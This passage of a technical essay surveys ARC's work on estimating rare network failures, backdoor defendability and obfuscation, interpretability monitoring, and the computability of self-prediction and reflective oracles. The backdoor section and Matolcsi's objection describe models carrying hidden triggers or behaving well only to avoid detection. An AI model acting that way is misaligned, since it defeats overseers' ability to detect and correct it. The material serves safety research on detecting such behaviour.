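The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the same inputs tended to satisfy all three, catastrophes could happen as often as once in a million runs. Testing could not show whether the conditions are independent, because even if the true probability of catastrophe were 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, three million runs would almost certainly contain no catastrophe. The evidence has to come from inside the network. For example, the weights might show that separate parts of the network compute the three conditions from unrelated parts of the input.

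ARC does not expect real networks to divide so neatly, or people to fully understand their structure. It imagines explanations in a formal language, perhaps as long as the list of weights, that only a program would read. Developers could then train a network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had occurred in testing.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is about estimating a program's average output. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c is part of the input, called the context, and x is the rest. For the bank's loan network, c could be the first five numbers in an application and x the other five. An estimator G receives θ, c, an explanation π and a number ε that sets the accuracy. It has to estimate the average output over all x, which here is the share of applications starting with c that the network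 approves.

The *matching sampling principle* states that every architecture has an estimator G, and that for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most proportional to θ in length, such that for every ε:

- G takes time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²), which is the time for 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)], where E is an average and Var is the variance of the outputs.
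- G is "mechanistic".

The error bound matches the error of 1/ε² random samples, so for ε = 0.01 the estimator must be as accurate as 10,000 test runs. The context prevents a trivial solution in which π just contains the answer. The loan network in this example has 10¹⁵ contexts, too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list an answer for each.

Ordinary sampling meets the first two requirements, so the principle adds only the third, that G be mechanistic. By "mechanistic", the Alignment Research Center (ARC) means that G reasons from the program's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose π suggests an average output of 0, and G then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural information connecting the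 other inputs to the tested ones. If the program does always return 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, and G would need that explanation to give the right answer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, which makes the principle hard to prove or refute.

An explanation might make up for the lack of samples. For example, suppose that only ten of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, and that by chance it returns 1 on about 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. A tester needs about 10,000 samples to distinguish this from 50 per cent. If π identifies the ten bits, G can check every combination and get the exact average in about a tenth of the runs. With time for only 512 runs, G would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in all cases, and expects the same methods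 to do much better on highly structured programs such as trained networks.

In one special case, the architecture is a universal machine, θ can be the code of any program, and every run stops after a million steps. The principle then implies that a single estimator works for all such programs, given a suitable explanation of each. This does not conflict with Turing's theorem, because every run has a time limit. ARC also considers a version in which G receives a random program without an explanation. G would have to search for structure itself, and its estimates would have to approach the right answer for every program as it was given more time.

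### The no-coincidence conjecture

The matching sampling principle assumes that surprising behaviour always has a short explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has similarly proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

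The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the circuit behaved like a random function, P would therefore hold with probability

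(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that some polynomial-time verifier V, given a circuit and an explanation, can recognise such reasons. V would accept at least one polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with property P, but would accept no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

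V is weaker than a proof checker, since it may wrongly accept some circuits. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they may be unable to rule out a circuit that has the property by pure chance. ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture turned out to be false. If the conjecture is true, explanations exist, but finding them could still be infeasible.

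Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They first needed random networks that give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They found that very wide and deep networks do this exactly when the activation function (the rule each neuron applies to its total input) is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because its output is never negative and averages about 0.4. In a random ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with every layer, which fits the evidence for simplicity bias. Subtracting the average from ReLU prevents this.

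Their conjecture is about random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. A rough calculation suggests that this is too common. Each output is negative half the time, so an input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and if they behaved independently, the property would hold for a share of

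(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e

or about 37 per cent of random networks. No verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would make the property rare again. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also note that they have shown a weaker form of independence than the one other researchers proved for reversible circuits.

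### Estimates for random networks

ARC researchers have found a more efficient way than sampling to estimate the average output of one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), feedforward networks in which every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. Each layer has n neurons, and the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are lists of n independent standard normal numbers. The method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over these inputs.

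Their method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks the distribution of inputs through the layers instead of running the network on individual inputs. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a normal one. The method calculates the effect of multiplying by the weights exactly and uses polynomials to approximate the effect of the activation function. For example, if a neuron's total input has a standard normal distribution, a formula gives an average output of about 0.4 after ReLU. The averages at the last layer are the estimate.

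The method keeps only cumulants up to some order K, and the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time

O(n / ε²)

whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their method is therefore faster by a factor of about n. The proof requires high accuracy, with ε² at most of order 1/n².

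They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, so that the average output was a probability. The method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. If that many runs had produced no such event, the 3/n rule would show only that its probability is likely to be below about one in 1,900.

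These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

Trained networks are a much harder problem. The method works because the values in a wide random network are close to normally distributed, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method cannot identify which ones to track. When Wu and colleagues used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. ARC compares handling random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The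 inductive step would be a method for updating the estimator after each training step, which ARC expects to be much more difficult. It has reported progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer when training changes only the second layer of weights.

### What the training run adds

If the matching sampling principle is true, an explanation exists, but there may be no way to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training program T turns a string of random choices, s, into weights T(s). For every T, there should be an explaining program E that receives the same s, takes at most about as long as T, and produces a suitable explanation E(s). The time and error bounds are the same, except that the error is averaged over training runs as well as contexts.

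E would follow training and add to the explanation as the weights acquire new structure. If E took as long as T, running both would take twice as much computation as training alone. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The finished weights and the code that runs them determine a network's every output, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing more about its behaviour from the training history. For anyone else, the history could save an enormous amount of work, just as the person who chose the two primes behind an RSA key never has to factor their product. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like this, studying them would be no better than testing, but a program that monitored the training could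 still have recorded the structure as it formed.

The history also shows how the training program selected the weights. Suppose that T generates a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is due to luck and selection, and nothing about the network's structure explains it. E can use the history to report the selection but cannot give a short proof of it, so G has to accept the report without checking it. ARC estimates that checking such claims would require increasing G's time limit by a factor of |θ|, the length of the weights in bits. For a billion 16-bit weights, |θ| is 16 billion.

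The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best guess is that explanations will be a form of compression. AlphaZero, for instance, is a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program could recreate its weights from the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed, but would take as long to run as the original training. The explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind.

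### What a finished program can conceal

Someone who can modify a network may deliberately hide behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise such an input when it arrives. They define a game in which every function belongs to a class F and returns 0 or 1:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from F.
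2. Chance selects one input from this distribution, the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can request random examples of its behaviour. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

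If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, as it does in learning theory. Up to a constant factor, the defender's chance of losing is

VC(F) · ε

until it reaches ½, the level of guessing. Defence is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). A network with 16 billion bits of weights has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion, so a defender could in principle catch alterations that affect far fewer than one input in 16 billion. Rarer alterations are easier to catch in this game because a function that differs from f on so few inputs must be very unusual for its class.

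The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a sample small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The defender uses the relearned function to predict the output for the given input, then repeats both steps with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the original function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

This strategy can take exponential time, but it is fast for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For some classes, reading the program is even faster. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with 1,000 leaves will check 30 or more bits for fewer than one input in a million. An alteration that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf that takes many checks to reach. A defender can therefore run the tree once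 and raise the alarm if it checks unusually many bits, without looking at any examples.

No such method works for programs in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. This means that an efficient defender facing the best attacker does hardly better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit.

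The theorem is about attackers who design a circuit to defeat analysis, and it does not show that ordinary training produces anything similar. It also assumes the defender has only the finished function. ARC concludes that analysis can withstand such an adversary only if it includes the training process. Analyzing the training would help the company that trains a model, but not someone who downloads the weights without a record of the training.

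### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, doubts that its programme can succeed for real models. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his critique.

His main concern is behaviour that comes from the data. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training texts did, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given. But "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" might then be taken as given too, and the explanation would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

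An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the preference should be for simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher added that a closed system such as a chess program should have no unexplained facts, and that it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning against a given opponent. ARC is also willing to use sampling to learn about the outside world, such as how often users ask for help with homework. It reasons that training may have shaped a model's weights to look good to us, but nothing has shaped the world in this way.

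Matolcsi also worries that the search for explanations could waste effort. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might rediscover Newton's theory and never reach the facts that matter for safety. ARC answers that the explanation only has to describe the structure that training put into the model, and that the estimator can use its running time to handle unstructured details.

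These replies clarify the plan but are not evidence that it works. ARC says it has spent very little time on concrete problems with real data, and another of its researchers accepted that any realistic application to alignment must deal with such problems.

### Explanations that people can understand

Most research on the inside of neural networks aims for explanations that people can read. Anthropic's interpretability team previously aimed mainly to explain a network's mechanisms in full, by splitting the network into understandable parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because developers need to investigate and catch misbehaviour in current models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith described a similar change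 at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

Lindsey also points out that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs reveal less about how they reach an answer. The team therefore considers it more urgent to monitor the activity inside a model while it runs. Such monitoring can show that something is wrong in a particular run, but it does not predict how often the model will fail on new inputs.

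Some researchers have become more hopeful about a full account. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated, from a random sample of 500, that about 70 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He preliminarily estimates about 90 per cent for a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi calls this an important result but warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

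Even a correct label for every neuron would not be enough to estimate how likely a rare failure is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that a neuron with a harmless meaning, such as one that responds to pointed objects, could be part of a dangerous plan when another neuron is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a failure may depend on many more than two neurons.

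## Can a program contain and predict itself?

When a program tries to predict itself, everything that determines its behaviour is already in the computer's memory, whereas someone studying a network from outside has to work from its outputs, its weights or a record of its training. Even with this access, a program can have a complete description of itself without simulating itself, and can simulate itself without learning its output in advance. Any program can be written to have its own description. It can also simulate itself, though the simulation generally lags behind the original. Whether it can know its output in advance depends on the program.

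### Programs that print themselves

It isn't obvious that a program can contain its own text. A program that prints a sentence has to contain both the sentence and an instruction to print it, so it is longer than what it prints. If we add the instruction to the sentence, the program grows too, and it remains longer than what it prints however many times we repeat this.

The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, discuss a Python program of this kind:

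```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name c. The second half inserts the template into itself. Python replaces %r with the whole template in quotation marks and %% with a single % sign, which produces exactly the line above. The program doesn't open its own file, so it needs no help from the operating system.

In the late 1940s John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that builds copies of itself. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in turn. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself, which avoids an endless series of blueprints within blueprints. The controller then attaches a copy of the blueprint to complete the new machine.

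### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can also calculate with its own text. Let g be any program with two inputs, a program's text and an ordinary input x. Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, states that there is a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = g(text of e, x)

For example, if g counts the characters in its first input, then e returns its own length. We can build e with a helper program:

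```
B(q, x):
    t = the text of a program that runs q
            with q's own text as its first input
    return g(t, x)
```

Let e be the program that runs B with B's own text as its first input. When e runs, q is B, so t is the text of e, and e returns g(text of e, x). Several diagonal arguments in earlier sections relied on this theorem to give a program its own text.

The idea also works outside ordinary programming. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses it to design a self-simulating set of tiles, in which large blocks of tiles behave like single tiles from the same set. The pattern contains a program that reads the bits of its own text from where the tiles store them.

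### Computers that simulate themselves

A program that has its own text can pass it to an interpreter and run a copy of itself. The copy will then run a copy too, and so on without end, but the nesting is finite at every moment. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, then after a million steps the first copy has completed about 100,000 steps, the copy inside it about 10,000, and the sixth copy only one.

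But if the program waits for its simulation to finish, it will run forever. To halt after n steps, it would have to simulate all n of them in fewer than n steps, which step-by-step simulation can't do. A program that simulates itself and then halts must therefore limit how many steps it simulates. Zhang and colleagues describe one that simulates itself for up to T steps, scores the result and writes a modified version of itself. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such programs exist, but not that the modifications are improvements.

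Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether a computer could simulate the whole universe around it, including itself. He divides a universe into a computer, whose memory can grow, and an environment with finitely many states. He assumes that time passes in steps and that some algorithm can calculate any later state from the initial one. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of everything at time t if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. By the recursion theorem, for every t there is a program n* that halts for every w and outputs

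g(t, w, n*)

Wolpert's example is a laptop with expandable memory. Its owner enters the state of the surroundings, which include the owner, then isolates the laptop and starts it. When it halts, its memory contains a description of the surroundings and of the laptop as they were at time t, when the laptop was still running this calculation.

A laptop cannot finish, by time t, a complete description of its surroundings and its own memory as they will be at time t. If it did, its memory at time t would contain that description, which would then have to be longer than itself. This argument doesn't depend on the laptop's speed. It applies only to complete descriptions, so it doesn't prevent the laptop from storing a correct forecast of one small fact, such as whether its final output will be an even number.

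A computer can also meet Wolpert's definition of self-simulation without forecasting anything, by accurately describing a moment that has already passed. It could do nothing until time t and then copy down what it observes. Isolating the computer prevents this, but an isolated computer can still count up to t, easily write down its own state at that moment, and calculate the state of its surroundings afterwards. Wolpert calls this a milder form of cheating.

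### Contradicting one's own forecast

Forecasts of a single yes-or-no answer avoid the problem of length, but some programs defeat them for a different reason. Let P be any program that reads another program's text and always finishes with "yes" or "no" as its forecast of that program's output. By Kleene's theorem, we can write:

```
contrary():
    me = the text of contrary
    if P(me) is "yes":  print "no"
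    otherwise:          print "yes"
```

This program is counter-predictive, like D in the halting proof, but it always finishes. Anyone can therefore compute its output by running P on the program's text and reversing the answer. The program has P's forecast before it prints anything, but the forecast is wrong because the program prints the opposite.

Small changes make self-prediction easy. If the program printed P's forecast instead of the opposite, the forecast would always be right. A program that always prints "yes" can also contain a correct forecast of its own output.

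### Lloyd's deciders

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied these ideas to human choice in *A Turing test for free will*. A *decider* is anything that takes in information and reaches a yes-or-no decision by a process a computer could simulate in principle. Deciders and problems can be arranged in a table, with a row for every decider d and a column for every problem k. The entry f(d, k) is d's answer to k, or "fail" if d never reaches one.

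In Lloyd's first theorem, deciders have unlimited time. No algorithm can then fill in the whole table, because doing so would mean determining which deciders ever reach a decision, which would solve the halting problem.

The second theorem is the earlier result about deadlines. It sets a limit of T steps, which may grow with the lengths of d and k, and counts silence as "no". Every entry is now computable, but no method can find them all within the limit. If one could, a decider g could use it to answer

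g(k) = NOT f(k, k)

within the limit as well. It would then have its own row in the table, and its answer in column g would have to be the opposite of itself. This is the argument behind the time hierarchy theorem.

Lloyd extends both results to deciders that can answer questions about deciders, including themselves. He concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." On his account, people generally can't know a decision without going through the process of making it, which is why they feel free even if physics determines their choices.

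The conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that any general method is sometimes too slow, not that every decider takes longer to predict itself than to decide. Lloyd's proposed test for believing in one's own free will has the same problem. Its four questions are whether you are a decider, whether a computer could simulate your reasoning, whether you can model yourself and others, and whether you can predict your own decisions. Lloyd says that anyone who answers "yes" to all four is lying. But someone who has ordered the same lunch for years may be telling the truth when they say they can predict their next order.

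### What follows for one particular agent

Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, object that the difficulty of prediction explains only why agents *appear* free. They imagine a cook called John, who chooses his breakfast according to his mood and memories. Scientists scan John and his apartment the night before, then lock the scan in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates his morning. Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts and feelings to get the right answer, and not on whether it finishes before or after breakfast. If every successful simulation has to reproduce those thoughts and feelings, John could reasonably regard them as the source of his choice.

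They conjecture that this holds for a large class of programs, but couldn't find a satisfactory exact statement of the conjecture. One obstacle is that a simulator could keep most of its simulated memory encrypted, so no simple procedure could find the copy of John's thoughts in it.

Some programs are clearly outside the class. One of their examples calculates an enormous prime number and then halts without printing anything, so a simulator that recognises this program can skip the calculation. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the work, adds that the programs that require step-by-step simulation may differ from one simulator to another. Some predictors might therefore have a shortcut for predicting John even if many do not.

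They raise this point about their own conjecture, but it also applies to Lloyd's theorems, which have the same order of quantifiers as the halting theorem. The proof doesn't show that the decider that defeats a given method is John, or that it would also defeat another method. Lloyd accepts that some deciders are always predictable and that all deciders are sometimes predictable.

A recent argument about self-knowledge has a similar gap. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can calculate, for every environment, how far ahead it can predict accurately. The proof is only a sketch, and it leaves room for good estimates in particular cases. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε grows roughly like ε·e^(λt), so it reaches the largest tolerable error, δ, after a time of about

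(1/λ) · ln(δ/ε)

If λ is 1 per day and the initial error is a millionth of the tolerable error, the horizon is about 14 days. An agent that knows these numbers can estimate its own horizon.

### Predictions told to their subject

Philosophers were debating self-prediction before Lloyd. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a machine from predicting its own future, even if classical physics determines everything it does. In 1960 the brain researcher Donald MacKay considered what happens when a person hears a prediction about their own future.

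Suppose that the brain is deterministic, and that a scientist writes down the complete state of a person's brain a minute from now. If the person reads the description and believes it, the new belief changes the brain, and the description is no longer correct. The scientist could instead write a description that will be correct if the person believes it. But that description would be false if the person didn't believe it, so the person wouldn't be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that no description exists that the person would be right to accept and wrong to reject. He called a free choice "logically indeterminate" in this sense.

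MacKay's argument works for complete descriptions because believing something always leaves some trace in the brain. A prediction of the choice alone is different. There are only four ways to respond to a yes-or-no prediction:

| Choice if told "yes" | Choice if told "no" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Yes" |
| No | No | "No" |
| Yes | No | Both |
| No | Yes | Neither |

The first two people ignore the prediction, so the scientist can announce a correct one to them. The third does whatever the scientist announces. This is closest to MacKay's case, because either prediction would come true if announced. Only the fourth, who behaves like the program contrary, makes a correct announcement impossible.

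If the scientist keeps the prediction secret, even the fourth person does one definite thing, and the prediction may be right. Lloyd accepts this, writing that a neuroscientist who monitors someone's brain might know the decision before that person does. His own example is a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order.

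The contradiction therefore arises only if the prediction reaches the system and changes what it does. Someone can announce the prediction to the system, or the system can calculate it, as contrary does by running P. An outsider with a computer ten times as fast could run P, reverse the answer, and know contrary's output before contrary prints it. But if the outsider wants to send the result to a program that will read it and do the opposite, the simulation has to include the message, whose content is what the simulation is supposed to find out.

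Keeping the prediction secret from the program removes this contradiction, but the prediction problem remains undecidable. The program t in the proof of Rice's theorem never receives a prediction, yet no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will print *delete*.

Two predictors that have to predict each other can't always both be right, even if they keep their predictions secret. Wolpert proved a result of this kind in 2008 for "inference devices", systems that answer questions about the world they belong to. Suppose device A has to answer "Will B say yes?" while B has to answer "Will A say no?". If both were right, A would say yes exactly when B did, and B would say yes exactly when A said no. These conditions contradict each other, so at least one device must be wrong, however powerful they are and whether or not they communicate.

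### Can a trained network hold its own weights?

None of these proofs depends on how a program was made. If P is a trained network, contrary includes the network's weights. Training does affect whether a particular system ignores, follows or defies forecasts of its own behaviour. Kleene's theorem shows that a program like contrary exists for every P, but not that gradient descent would produce one. A language model that follows instructions can still behave like contrary if a user asks it to forecast its own behaviour and then do the opposite.

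Training also affects whether a system has a description of itself. The self-printing program works because a programmer wrote its text to match its output, but networks can learn to do something similar. In 2018 Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson reported training small networks that, given the position of one of their own weights, returned approximately its value. When they also trained a network to classify images, the two tasks interfered with each other. Ordinary training does not reward this ability, and although a network uses its weights in every calculation, it does not normally receive their values as input.

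*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* explains a distinction that von Neumann's work suggests. An outsider can give a finite system a complete description of itself, which the system can use to simulate itself, but the system cannot in general obtain that description by inspecting itself. A network that could only observe its own outputs would face the same problem as someone trying to work out Turing's Manchester program from its replies.

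Developers could give a language model its own weights as text, but this would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries just under 16 bits, so a billion 16-bit weights would fill about a billion tokens. An agent with access to the weights file can run it as a copy of itself instead of reading it. If the copy receives the same input and makes the same random choices, and the arithmetic is repeatable, it will give the same output. The agent can therefore predict a single run exactly with one extra run.

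The regress can return, however, if the prompt instructs the model to query a copy of itself before answering. The copy receives the same prompt and queries another copy, and this continues unless someone gives one copy a different prompt. That copy then responds to a different input from the original.

A network might instead contain a compressed model of itself. Zhang and colleagues note that a useful self-description need not list every weight. They judge that current language models have incomplete access to themselves, and base this on the models' architecture and experiments rather than Kleene's theorem alone.

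A self-model smaller than the network can be right about every input only if the network is larger than it needs to be, because such a self-model could replace the network. Otherwise, the self-model must be wrong about some inputs, though it may still be right about most of those that occur in practice. Lloyd's wife, for example, could predict his lunch without a model of his neurons.

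## Can probabilistic beliefs make self-prediction consistent?

The program contrary makes every forecast of its output wrong, because the forecast must be "yes" or "no" and the program prints the opposite. A forecaster that may answer with a probability has more options. For example, if a program reads the forecast and then tosses a fair coin, a forecast of 50 per cent stays correct after the program has read it.

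Forecasting with probabilities raises a different problem, because a Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses. That condition is hard to meet when the world contains the agent itself or others like it.

### The grain of truth problem

Suppose an agent considers every world that some program can simulate within a certain time limit. To make a prediction, it has to combine the predictions of all these programs, which generally takes longer than the limit. A program that simulates a world containing the agent also has to do the agent's calculations, so it exceeds the limit and the agent doesn't consider it. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it also makes the agent slower. Solomonoff induction considers all programs, but it is not computable, so no program can simulate a world that contains it.

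Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem for repeated games in 1993. In the simplest case, a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the other players actually use. If a player gives the true strategy a probability of one in a thousand, their total prediction loss is at most about 10 bits more than if they had known it in advance, however long the game lasts. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

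The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some set round or until anyone defects, and then always defects. A player who expects the opponent to defect in round 10 may do best by defecting from round 9, which is also a strategy in the class. But the class leaves out even simple strategies such as copying the opponent's last move.

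Matching Pennies shows why larger classes are difficult. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs, they cannot both predict each other correctly and play their best response, because the loser would always do better by switching. If each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ends. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that a device for solving the halting problem would not help, because it could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the same device.

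### A program that contradicts an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a different hypothetical device, the *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. For a program that is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle O must obey two rules:

- If P(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) is always "yes".
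- If P(M outputs 1) < p, then O(M, p) is always "no".

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of "yes". Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a question.

The following program tries to contradict the oracle:

```
M:
    if O(M, 1/2) is "yes":  output 0
    otherwise:              output 1
```

If M output 1 with probability above ½, the oracle would always answer "yes", and M would always output 0. If the probability were below ½, the oracle would always answer "no", and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly ½. The oracle may then randomise, and it must answer "yes" half the time so that M outputs 1 with probability ½.

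Thresholds other than ½ also work. If M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.8, the only consistent solution is that M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8 and the oracle returns "yes" with probability 0.2.

The oracle's answers about M's probabilities are therefore correct, but they don't show what M will output on a particular run. M also cannot determine the exact probability with finitely many queries. It can query ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on, halving the range each time, but the true probability of ½ will always be at one end of the range. M cannot determine which end, so it has no definite forecast to contradict.

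### Why a consistent oracle exists

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to M's question. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below ½, the rules require the oracle to answer "yes" with probability 1. If x is above ½, they require probability 0. If x is exactly ½, they allow any probability.

A consistent oracle needs a value of x that the rules allow, which is a point where this graph meets the diagonal y = x. The graph is at height 1 on the left and height 0 on the right, so without the middle case it would never meet the diagonal. Allowing randomisation adds a vertical line at x = ½, which crosses the diagonal at height ½.

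The general proof does this for all programs and questions at once. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a list of the oracle's probabilities of answering "yes" and the programs' probabilities of outputting 1, then define which lists could follow from it. The oracle's new probabilities must obey the rules, and each program's new probability must match what its next step would produce. For example, if a program is about to toss a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the listed probabilities that it outputs 1 after heads and after tails. A list that can follow from itself describes a reflective oracle. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, even though the list has infinitely many entries.

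The proof also covers programs that may never halt. The oracle counts the probability of never halting toward one of the possible outputs, so every program's output probabilities sum to 1.

### What limit-computability costs

A fixed-point theorem shows that an oracle exists but not how to find one. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended this to programs with more than two possible outputs. At stage k, their search builds a table of probabilities for the first k questions, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the programs for k steps to check for contradictions. If it finds no acceptable extension of the table for the next stage, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the search eventually stops revising any given entry except to add precision.

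There is no general way to tell that an entry has settled. The search is also extremely slow, because even for programs with two outputs there are about 10³⁰ possible tables at stage 10.

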